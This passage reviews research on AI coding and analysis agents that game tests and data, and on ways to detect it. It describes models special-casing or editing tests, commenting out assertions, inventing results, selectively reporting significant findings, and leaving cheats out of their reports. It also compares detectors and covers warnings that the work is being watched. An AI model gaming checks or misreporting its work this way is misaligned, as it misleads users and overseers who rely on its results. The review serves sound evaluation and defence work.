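Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on LiveCodeBench, all of which forbade changing the tests, in capital letters. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions added only a request to follow the specification, with or without a request to pass all the tests. The strictest version also told the agent to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code around the tests. It nearly eliminated cheating without significantly changing scores on the original, solvable puzzles. The same kind of wording helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks, so instructions that work in a simple setting can't be relied on in a complicated one.

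Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks because agents could no longer learn from failing tests. With read-only tests, agents could see the tests, but any edits were discarded before scoring. Honest performance recovered, and cheating fell most for models such as Opus 4.1 that relied on editing tests. Agents could still special-case the tests, but read-only access looks close to a complete remedy for exclusion, because an agent can't delete, skip or loosen a test it can't edit. The settings that select the tests need the same protection, though, and file permissions can't stop an agent from dismissing a failure in its summary.

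For GPT-5, the option to stop reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks far more than strict instructions did. Agents that found an error in the task could submit a fixed phrase asking for human help, which ended the run at once, so they faced no further pressure to pass. The strict instructions also told agents to stop, but in the ordinary set-up an agent that stopped and explained itself received another failure message and another turn. In one such run, GPT-5 recognised that a test contradicted itself, wrote that it would not modify the test, and submitted correct code, which scored zero. After five failed submissions, it passed by writing an object that compares as equal to any text.

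The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1, and it slightly lowered scores on the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues still recommend it, and the trade seems worthwhile when someone is available to read the flags.

### Have newer models stopped?

More recent figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests of a new model. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the problems when given no special instructions and 20.0% when instructed not to hack. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

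These rates can't be compared with those from ImpossibleBench, because the tasks, instructions and harnesses differ. In Anthropic's own comparison, the newer model hacked less often, but it still hacked one problem in five after being told not to. In the same summary, instructions against hacking didn't always reduce it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instructions cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often with them (31.6%) than without them (24.0%).

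Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. An agent that edits a forbidden test ignores a constraint, and one that reports the resulting pass as a success comes close to making a false claim. However, the finding comes from a broad automated audit of the model's behaviour, and test exclusion is at most a small part of that. The finding is consistent with Ghosh's result for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which special-cased impossible tasks but never left an edited test behind. Editing tests against instructions is probably becoming less common in new Claude models, though the evidence is thin and comes from several kinds of evaluation.

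### Tasks that an honest agent can pass

An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. Most real tasks aren't like that, and agents cheat far less often on ordinary benchmarks.

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models, used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. People then checked each case of successful cheating it found. In the SWE-bench Verified logs, five models had each attempted 498 tasks once. The search found that o4-mini had passed 5 tasks by disabling checks in the code or adding logic that served only the tests. It found no such passes by GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

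Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that 0.2% of logs contain a success of this kind. They present this figure as a lower bound, since the search may have missed cases. It matches 5 out of 2,490, so the denominator is evidently all attempts, including failed ones. For o4-mini alone, the share is 1%.

Even these five aren't straightforward examples of dropped tests. In the one that CAISI shows, the bug was that an assertion in the program itself failed under certain conditions. The bug description suggested removing duplicate entries so that the assertion would hold, but o4-mini commented out the assertion instead. This removed one of the program's own safeguards but left every test in the count.

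All five models also occasionally edited test files, with o4-mini doing so most often, in eight instances. Some edits changed expected outputs or suppressed errors, and others skipped failing tests. None of these edits worked, because the harness restores the test files before grading the result. CAISI's count of successful cheating therefore leaves out these attempts, though some might have succeeded in a project without that protection.

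The contrast with ImpossibleBench is striking because the tasks have the same origin. GPT-5 cheated its way through 76% of the altered SWE-bench Verified tasks, yet CAISI found no pass by GPT-5 that relied on gaming the tests among 498 unaltered ones. Differences in harness and instructions may explain some of the gap, and so may cases that the search missed. But the main reason is surely that an agent that can fix the bug has little use for a shortcut. A rough way to put the two kinds of evidence together is:

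share of tasks with cheating = (share with no honest solution in reach × cheating rate on those) + (share with one in reach × cheating rate on those)

ImpossibleBench estimates how often agents cheat on tasks they can't pass honestly, but it can't show what share of an agent's work such tasks make up. Suppose an agent cheats on half of the tasks it can't pass honestly and on none of the others. If such tasks make up 2% of its work, it cheats on 1% of all its tasks, and if they make up 20%, it cheats on 10%. Whether a task can be passed honestly depends on the agent as well as the task, because a correct test that is too hard for the agent also leaves it without an honest way to pass.

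*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured cheating on tasks that can be solved honestly but also offer shortcuts. Each task takes several steps, such as cleaning data, training a small statistical model and evaluating the result. Some tasks form chains in which each one needs the output of the one before. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains, so a 0% result doesn't rule out occasional exploits.

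One shortcut is to skip a verification step that the instructions require. This has the same effect as narrowing which tests run, since a check that never runs can't fail. Thaman counts it as "sequence manipulation", along with inventing the results of intermediate steps and forging signs that a step is complete. Sequence manipulation was the most common type of exploit in the chains, but the category is too broad to show how often agents skipped verification.

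In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoided a whole series of checks at once. The task was to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. The agent read the program that would check its submission and worked out that it never loaded the trained model. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman found that agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits, often presenting the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving.

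Thaman also closed some of the loopholes, for example by removing the grader's files from where the agent could read them. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. When an honest solution is available, most of the cheating seems to depend on an easy-to-see shortcut.

Models produced more exploits on harder tasks, even models that had produced almost none on the standard ones. This fits the idea that agents cheat when they are unlikely to succeed honestly. Zhong and colleagues found in ImpossibleBench that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easier, but this doesn't contradict the first result. An honest agent can't pass any task in ImpossibleBench, so the difficulty of the original mostly affects how much of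 the project an agent must understand before it can find a way to cheat.

### Do agents delete tests in real projects?

Benchmarks don't show how agents behave in the projects where people use them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one. All were merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java repositories. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin.

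The pull requests with agents deleted tests less often than the human ones, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.77 depending on the kind of change. If 10% of a project's human pull requests deleted a test, these ratios would imply that 5.4% to 7.9% of pull requests of the same size with an agent did. The pull requests with agents also modified existing tests less often (odds ratios of 0.70 to 0.76) and added new ones more often (1.50 to 1.58).

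Projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents, and a simple total mixes the two. Across all repositories, the two groups changed test code about equally often, in 60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests. When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository and adjusted for their size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher for those with agents.

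Deleting a test is often the right thing to do, so a low rate of deletion doesn't necessarily mean that agents are more scrupulous than people about failing tests. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs in which programmers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code those tests exercised no longer existed. Agents may delete few tests because they show restraint, because they get fewer of the jobs that involve removing old code, or because they leave obsolete tests in place.

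The sample also contains only merged work. If a reviewer objected when an agent deleted a failing test, the project may have rejected the pull request, or someone may have restored the test before the merge. In either case, the study would not count the deletion. It therefore covers only what gets through review, and agents may try to delete failing tests much more often.

Milanese and colleagues identified agents by traces such as branch names, account names, or a line crediting the agent as co-author. Some of the pull requests they counted as human must come from people who used an agent without leaving such a trace, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are. In the agent group, people and agents worked together, and the data don't reliably show which of them deleted a given test.

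Deletion is also only one of the five kinds of exclusion. A skip mark or a loosened assertion would normally appear as a modification. Agents' pull requests modify tests less often than human ones, and add assertions more often when they do, so it seems unlikely that agents weaken tests much more often than humans do. They could still do so slightly more often, because the count of modifications doesn't distinguish weakened tests from improved ones. Changes to the settings that select tests may not touch any test code, and when an agent dismisses a failure in its description of the pull request, the tests stay unchanged.

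Other research on pull requests is even less useful for measuring exclusion. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. They did not count deleted files, so a pull request that removed ten failing tests and added one would count only as contributing a test.

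## Do agents also leave out inconvenient data and results?

An agent that analyses data has more opportunities to exclude inconvenient cases than one that repairs code. A software project usually has tests before the agent starts, but in a data analysis the agent often chooses which records to use, which comparisons to run and what counts as a positive answer. Researchers already delegate much of this work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

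Suppose a school authority asks an agent whether a tutoring scheme raised exam marks. The agent could leave out rows of data, such as those from a school where marks fell. It could leave out whole analyses, by comparing marks in six subjects and reporting only the one that improved. It could also leave out the decision rule. For example, its plan might count the scheme as a success only if marks rise in at least four of the six subjects. If marks rise in two and the agent concludes that the scheme works without mentioning the rule, readers won't know that four were required, even if every row and result is still in the files.

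### Do agents remove rows?

There is little direct evidence that agents remove rows because they are inconvenient. The closest documented case involves "AI scientist" systems, which use language models to propose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system had to train a program to classify strings of symbols by a hidden rule. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%.

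Each system made 20 attempts. Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data in one attempt and invented a dataset in another, and it disclosed this in neither paper. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data in five attempts and did not always disclose it. It reported a test accuracy of 100% in three of those five and 97.5% in a fourth, all far above what the supplied data allowed.

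These systems don't seem to have picked out the rows they were getting wrong, though the papers would still mislead a reader. In its logs, Agent Laboratory explained the invented dataset as a way to speed up training or prototyping, and that attempt scored only 66%, below the ceiling of 70%. Dropping rows at random also leaves a score roughly unchanged, so the perfect scores probably came from invented data with no flipped answers.

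One of the systems did avoid hard test sets. Luo and colleagues asked The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory to each choose 4 of 20 datasets, which ranged over five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose its datasets before it had any results of its own, so it was selecting easier tests rather than removing bad results. A test on easy datasets can still be fair, but it reveals little about performance on hard ones.

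### How often does an agent report a chance finding?

Dropping whole analyses is much better documented. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. When there is no effect, about one test in twenty meets that threshold by chance. An analyst who runs many tests and reports the best one will get a significant result far more often than that.

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. If the 18 measurements were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

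1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" from data with no true effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four was 98%. Rates far above 60% suggest that some agents also searched among subgroups or different sets of control variables, which the instructions did not rule out. An agent that reports an effect found only among parents, for example, has left out everyone else's rows as well as the other analyses.

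The request invited a search, so these rates don't show what agents do when given a precise question. But nobody asked the agents to overstate the evidence, and a p-value of 0.03 overstates it if the agent chose the test because it gave a low p-value.

The agents sometimes tried to allow for this with a standard correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents' choice of which tests to count also depended on the data. For example, if an agent looks at 18 outcomes but lists only 6, a p-value of 0.005 passes a simple correction for 6 tests, where the threshold is 0.0083, but would fail one for all 18, where it is 0.0028.

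To measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results, Gunsilius and colleagues run the agent again on many random subsets of the data. They calculate how often it chooses the original analysis when that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally, and divide this by how often it chooses that analysis overall. They then multiply the reported p-value by this ratio, called the selection multiplier, to correct it. A multiplier of 1 means the results had no influence on the choice, while a multiplier of 2 turns a p-value of 0.03 into 0.06.

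The agents varied widely on real data. GPT-6.1-Sol, asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known dataset on minimum wages, was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On a dataset about immigration, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it returned to its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it hasn't searched for a good result is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

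### Selection built into the software

In the AI scientist systems, the software encourages selection. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues checked whether the two systems follow this rule by giving each one sets of five candidate experiments. At first, the candidate with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, which should not have affected the systems' choices.

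The reversal changed which candidates both systems chose. Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 82% of trials before and 31.5% after. In 49% of trials after the reversal, it chose the candidate that was worst on everything except the test data, up from none before. Both systems include a scoring step with access to the test results, so their designers could remove much of this bias by hiding those results. Both systems also use language models that are more than a year old. When two equally valid measures of accuracy disagreed, neither system consistently reported the more flattering one.

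### Can a stated belief change the result?

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyse four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

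Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and their final choices favoured their assigned beliefs even more. On the immigration question, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration was unrelated to attitudes to welfare.

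The reported analyses mostly looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. For each one, the reviewers saw a summary of that analysis and could not have known about the other 99. The agents in this experiment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gunsilius and colleagues write that the latest models appear to resist this kind of steering, so the effect may already be weaker.

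### The missing decision rule

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with neutral instructions. In another 20 runs each, they told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

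| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average share of estimates that significantly supported it | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

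After the instruction, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed and only about a quarter of them significantly supported the hypothesis. Someone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to plans that left out a decision rule. With neutral instructions, Claude Code might plan to declare support only if at least four of six estimates, one for each survey question, were negative and significant. Such a rule is hard to satisfy when most estimates are close to zero. Under the instruction to seek support, 12 of the 20 plans had no decision rule, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support. With neutral instructions, 9 plans had no rule, and only 2 of those runs ended in support. Openly relaxing a rule was less common. They found three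 such runs, including one in which the agent loosened the threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

Leaving the rule out of the plan can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs ended in support and only 12 had no rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have ended in support, compared with none of the 11 runs with a rule under neutral instructions. A bigger change was in the conclusions, where the number that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Writing a rule down first (a simple form of pre-registration) evidently helped little if the agent didn't have to apply it.

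Codex's verdicts moved much less, from 3 to 5 in 20, which could easily be chance. It wrote more rules under the instruction, but it also used easier rules more often. Under these, the hypothesis counted as supported if either of two measures of immigration gave a significant result. Human researchers don't tie their conclusions tightly to their results either. Among the 73 human teams that had analysed the same question, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

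Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that gave the agents the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates didn't detectably move, and the changes in verdicts were small enough to be noise. This doesn't necessarily contradict Miao and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the statistical models an agent submitted, while Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one of a hundred, which leaves far more room for a belief to influence the answer. Miao and colleagues also compared opposite beliefs and used a different Claude model.

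### Which requests do agents refuse?

Agents do refuse requests that look like plain misconduct. In a test from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor asked the agent to change a recorded experimental result. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi-K2.6 both recognised this as fabrication and left the file unchanged. That is only one scenario, and altering a result is easier to recognise as wrong than leaving one out.

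Asher and colleagues (2026) tested subtler wording in 640 sessions. Two coding agents reanalysed four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, describe the eight prompts as combining two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. But they did search for a favourable analysis when a prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. This inflated the estimates most in studies whose design left the analyst more choices. The instruction that changed Claude Code's verdicts on immigration also asked for "defensible" approaches and contained nothing that sounded like fraud.

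A similar nudge made agents less likely to report that something was missing. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included tasks in which the data or code was unavailable and the right response was to say so. When the prompt encouraged agents to search for the published result, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Accuracy across all tasks held steady or improved, so the drop would not have been visible in an overall score.

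Encouraging a model to find something positive doesn't always produce a false finding. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of study results, with instructions that ranged from neutral to strongly slanted, and had another model judge the 480 responses. Only 5 made a result look better than it was. When told to find signs of significance in a study too small to settle the question, the model misdescribed the evidence in all 30 responses, but mostly by presenting it as a credible finding of no effect. Pressure in the other direction did more harm, and when told to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. The model had no data to reanalyse in any of these tests, so it couldn't search for a better result and leave out the rest.

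### Users who keep asking for a higher score

People can also push an agent towards a shortcut without asking for it. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on 34 machine-learning tasks. Each workspace included a public evaluation file with the correct answers, while a separate private set stayed hidden from the agent. Each task ran for up to 30 rounds, and after each round a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one.

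The agents exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, usually by copying them or training on them. Every case still counted toward the score, so this is closer to special-casing than to exclusion, but it shows what an agent may do when a user watches only one score. In a smaller preliminary test, every run reached a perfect public score, while accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. Agents that did better on the private data tended to exploit the public answers more often.

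Under stronger pressure, the first exploit came at round 4 on average, rather than at about round 20. An explicit prohibition cut the share of runs with an exploit from 100% to 8.3%, a much larger improvement than strict instructions achieved on the SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' tasks left room for honest progress.

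## How can dropped cases be detected, and does checking deter agents?

Detecting dropped cases requires looking at more than the score. The simplest check is to count the tests properly, which takes a few lines of code. The most laborious is to have a language model, and then a person, read everything the agent did.

### Adding up the tests

Suppose a booking program has a fixed case list of 12 tests, of which 8 pass and 4 fail. An agent repairs the code behind one failure, deletes the second failing test, marks the third as skipped and changes the settings so that the fourth doesn't run. It also writes two new tests, which pass. The test program now prints 11 passes, 1 skip and no failures, and the total is still 12.

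To reconcile this result, an evaluator looks up every test on the fixed list by name and checks that the numbers add up:

passed + failed + skipped + not run = tests on the list

| | Test program's summary | Matched to the fixed list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 11 | 9 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 |
| Skipped | 1 | 1 |
| Not run | Not shown | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The pass rate is therefore 9 out of 12, or 75%. Comparing the totals would not have revealed the two missing tests, because the two new tests kept the total the same.

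This check catches deleted, skipped and filtered tests. A failed test still counts as failed even if the agent explains the failure away in its summary. But the check misses loosened assertions and special-casing, because every test on the list still runs and passes. It also works only if the agent can't alter the program that produces the results.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) describes a tool that removes unneeded code from an agent's finished patch (its set of changes) and uses a simpler count. After each removal, the tool reruns the agent's tests and requires the same number of passes as before. That number must be above zero, so a run in which no tests ran doesn't count as a pass.

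### Comparing the files before and after

Comparing the test and configuration files with the originals can also expose a loosened assertion. But adding tests is normally part of the job, so an alarm triggered by any change to a test file would go off most of the time. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file.

A narrower screen is more useful. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, looked for removed assertions, added skip markers, and cases where the agent's version of the tests passed but the project's original tests failed. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, since the task asked for new tests. The screen found no added skip markers and no cases where a pass on the agent's version hid a failing original test.

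Even a correct alarm may not mean that the agent gained anything. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial agents 154 hard programming puzzles, with the test files in the same folder as the solution. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script five times, always after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. It also edited the script once to remove a time limit, but its solution was correct under the original script too.

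Comparing the final files also misses any edits the agent has undone. In three of the runs that Ghosh recorded for *Truthgate*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the test file so that the impossible assertion would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next step. One of those runs went on to pass by special-casing. The test-file edits appeared only in a log of every step. They couldn't raise the score, which depended on the final files, but an agent could still cite test results obtained this way in its summary.

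### Rerunning the original tests elsewhere

An evaluator can make most edits to the tests harmless by copying the finished code to a clean machine, restoring the original tests and settings, and running the tests there. SWE-bench restores its test files this way before grading. This method requires one more run of the suite and counters deletions, skips, filters and loosened assertions. If an agent has dismissed a failure as flaky, running that test several times will often show whether it is.

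The original tests can be out of date, though. If a customer asks for prices in euros, a test that expects dollars should fail once the code is changed, so someone has to decide which old tests the task was meant to change.

Rerunning the tests doesn't catch special-casing. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave seven models 20 small tasks, such as recognising a palindrome. Each task had four tests that agreed with its specification and one that contradicted it. Agents cheated in 467 of 840 runs. They edited the test file in only 27 of those, and in the other 440 they made the solution pass the contradictory test.

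### Tests the agent never sees

An agent can't drop a test it doesn't know about, and can't easily special-case it. Hidden tests also show how poorly an agent's own tests may predict whether its code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the hidden pass rate averaged 52.9% when the agent's last self-test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed.

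Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of the test cases for each puzzle, up to ten. They read all fourteen submissions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks. Three were heuristics, which exploit a pattern in the tests without solving the problem in general. The other four were genuine attempts at a general solution that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

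The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every hidden test because the test cases for that puzzle were poorly chosen. In other runs, an agent hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results did not expose the hard-coding.

*SpecBench* turns this comparison into a measurement:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

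Its visible tests check one feature at a time, and its held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. In one database task, an agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The program could join two tables and group rows separately, but it couldn't group rows by a column from a joined table.

Across the benchmark's 30 tasks, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap varied widely and tended to be larger for bigger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

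*SpecBench* calls this difference the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from features that didn't work together. Claude Opus 4.6 built Claude's C Compiler under human supervision and without using the benchmark. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its own test suite had never checked for. A gap is therefore a reason to look at the code, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent cheated.

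Earlier in the run that produced the lookup-table "compiler", the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software directing the search kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

### Breaking the code on purpose

In mutation testing, a program plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests to see whether any test fails. If the original suite catches 15 of 20 faults and the agent's version catches 11 of the same 20, the agent has weakened the tests, even if their names and number haven't changed.

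*SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example of a weak test written by GPT-5.4 for a function that handles email rules. Evaluators replaced the function's whole body with a line that returns zero, and the test still passed. Its assertions included one that the result should be zero.

The method is slow because the tests have to run again for every planted fault. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends it especially when a single agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the outcome, but describes it as the likely bottleneck in thorough testing. Some planted faults don't change what the program does, so no test can catch them and a perfect score isn't a sensible target.

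Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, the older tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. The older tests were at a disadvantage because they weren't written for the new code. Still, most of the agents' tests evidently detect some faults. However, the sample contains only patches that solved the task, and an agent has more reason to weaken a test when it is failing the task.

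### A language model as judge

A language model can read the agent's code, or its whole log, and judge whether the agent cheated. This is the only automatic method here that can assess the agent's explanation for dropping a case. For example, if the agent calls a failure flaky, a model with the log can check whether the agent ever reran the test.

Gabor and colleagues found judges more useful than held-out tests. On puzzles with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. On the few puzzles with ambiguous or faulty tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. There were only about a dozen hacks in total, and the researchers didn't read every submission that no detector had flagged.

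How well a judge detects cheating depends a good deal on what it is given. GPT-5 was given the problem and the finished solution but not the tests. In both cases it missed, the agent had changed its program to fit a wrong test, which looks like an honest mistake to anyone who can't see that test. A judge without the tests couldn't detect a deleted test either.

Judges also do worse on harder material. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a judge on longer tasks. Gabor and colleagues report that it flagged 4.6% of the honest runs and missed 16.7% of the hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tests judges on a much wider range of tricks. *SpecBench* cites a macro F1 score of 63% for GPT-5.2 on that benchmark's 517 logs, far below the near-perfect results on small puzzles. Macro F1 also counts false alarms, so 63% isn't the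 share of hacks caught.

*MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent logs, reports a better result. Its best judge reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run 96% of the time. This score doesn't determine where to set the threshold for an alarm.

### The Truthgate study

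In *Truthgate*, published in November 2026, Ghosh compared several of these methods on the same runs. The tasks came from the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, so any agent that passed had cheated. Each agent worked in a sealed container with no network access. Software outside the container logged every action and ran hidden tests on a copy of the agent's files after it had finished.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the passes came on tasks with a single altered test, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. No model passed a task whose tests contradicted each other, because a single special case can't satisfy contradictory tests. Sonnet and Haiku cheated another 9 times in runs where the instructions included a warning, which brought the total to 55.

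| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model judge reading the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Judge reading only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The fixed rules looked for signs such as edited test files, network use, and values copied from the tests into the solution. They missed special cases that didn't copy such values, such as code that gave the wrong answer whenever every input was zero.

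The fixed rules caught only about half of the 55 cheats, but all 55 were special-casing, which rules are bad at recognising. Ghosh also ran 60 scripted cheats that tampered with the tests in disguised ways, and the rules and the judge both caught all 60. Fixed rules may therefore be nearly as good as a judge at detecting excluded cases, although a real agent might cheat in ways the scripts didn't include.

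The judge could catch every cheat from the final report alone because all 55 reports named the special case. After each run, Ghosh had asked the agent to tell the user what it had changed, why, and anything else they should know. One report from Sonnet admitted that the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input".

Without that question, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cheats in what they wrote during the run, and Haiku disclosed two of its three. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote nothing for the user to read while they worked, so they more often left a cheat unmentioned than gave a false account of it. Asking for a report takes almost no effort, and on these models it worked as well as any other detector.

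Other models disclose less. Agents in Ozer and Nti's study had to submit a report, but they clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification in only 142 of the 467 cheating runs (30%). Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120. One report by GPT-5.6 Sol described a wrong temperature conversion as the test suite's "calibration expectation". The request was worded differently from Ghosh's, which may explain part of the difference, but an evaluator can't assume that an agent will disclose its cheating.

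*Truthgate* was written by one researcher at a small laboratory, who spent about $318 on access to the models. It covers three models from one developer, on tasks that each involve a single function. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it was judging its own work and that of other models from the same developer. But Ghosh registered the hypotheses in advance and reports several that failed, including the prediction that the rules would catch cheats the judge missed.

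### Does a warning stop the cheating?

Ghosh also tested whether adding one sentence to the instructions would change Sonnet's behavior. Ghosh used the same 60 impossible tasks for each version of the instructions, along with 30 ordinary tasks to see whether honest work suffered.

| Sentence added | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Passes on 30 ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22 | 29 |
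| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work | 6 | 28 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 29 |
| An instruction not to special-case tests | 1 | 28 |

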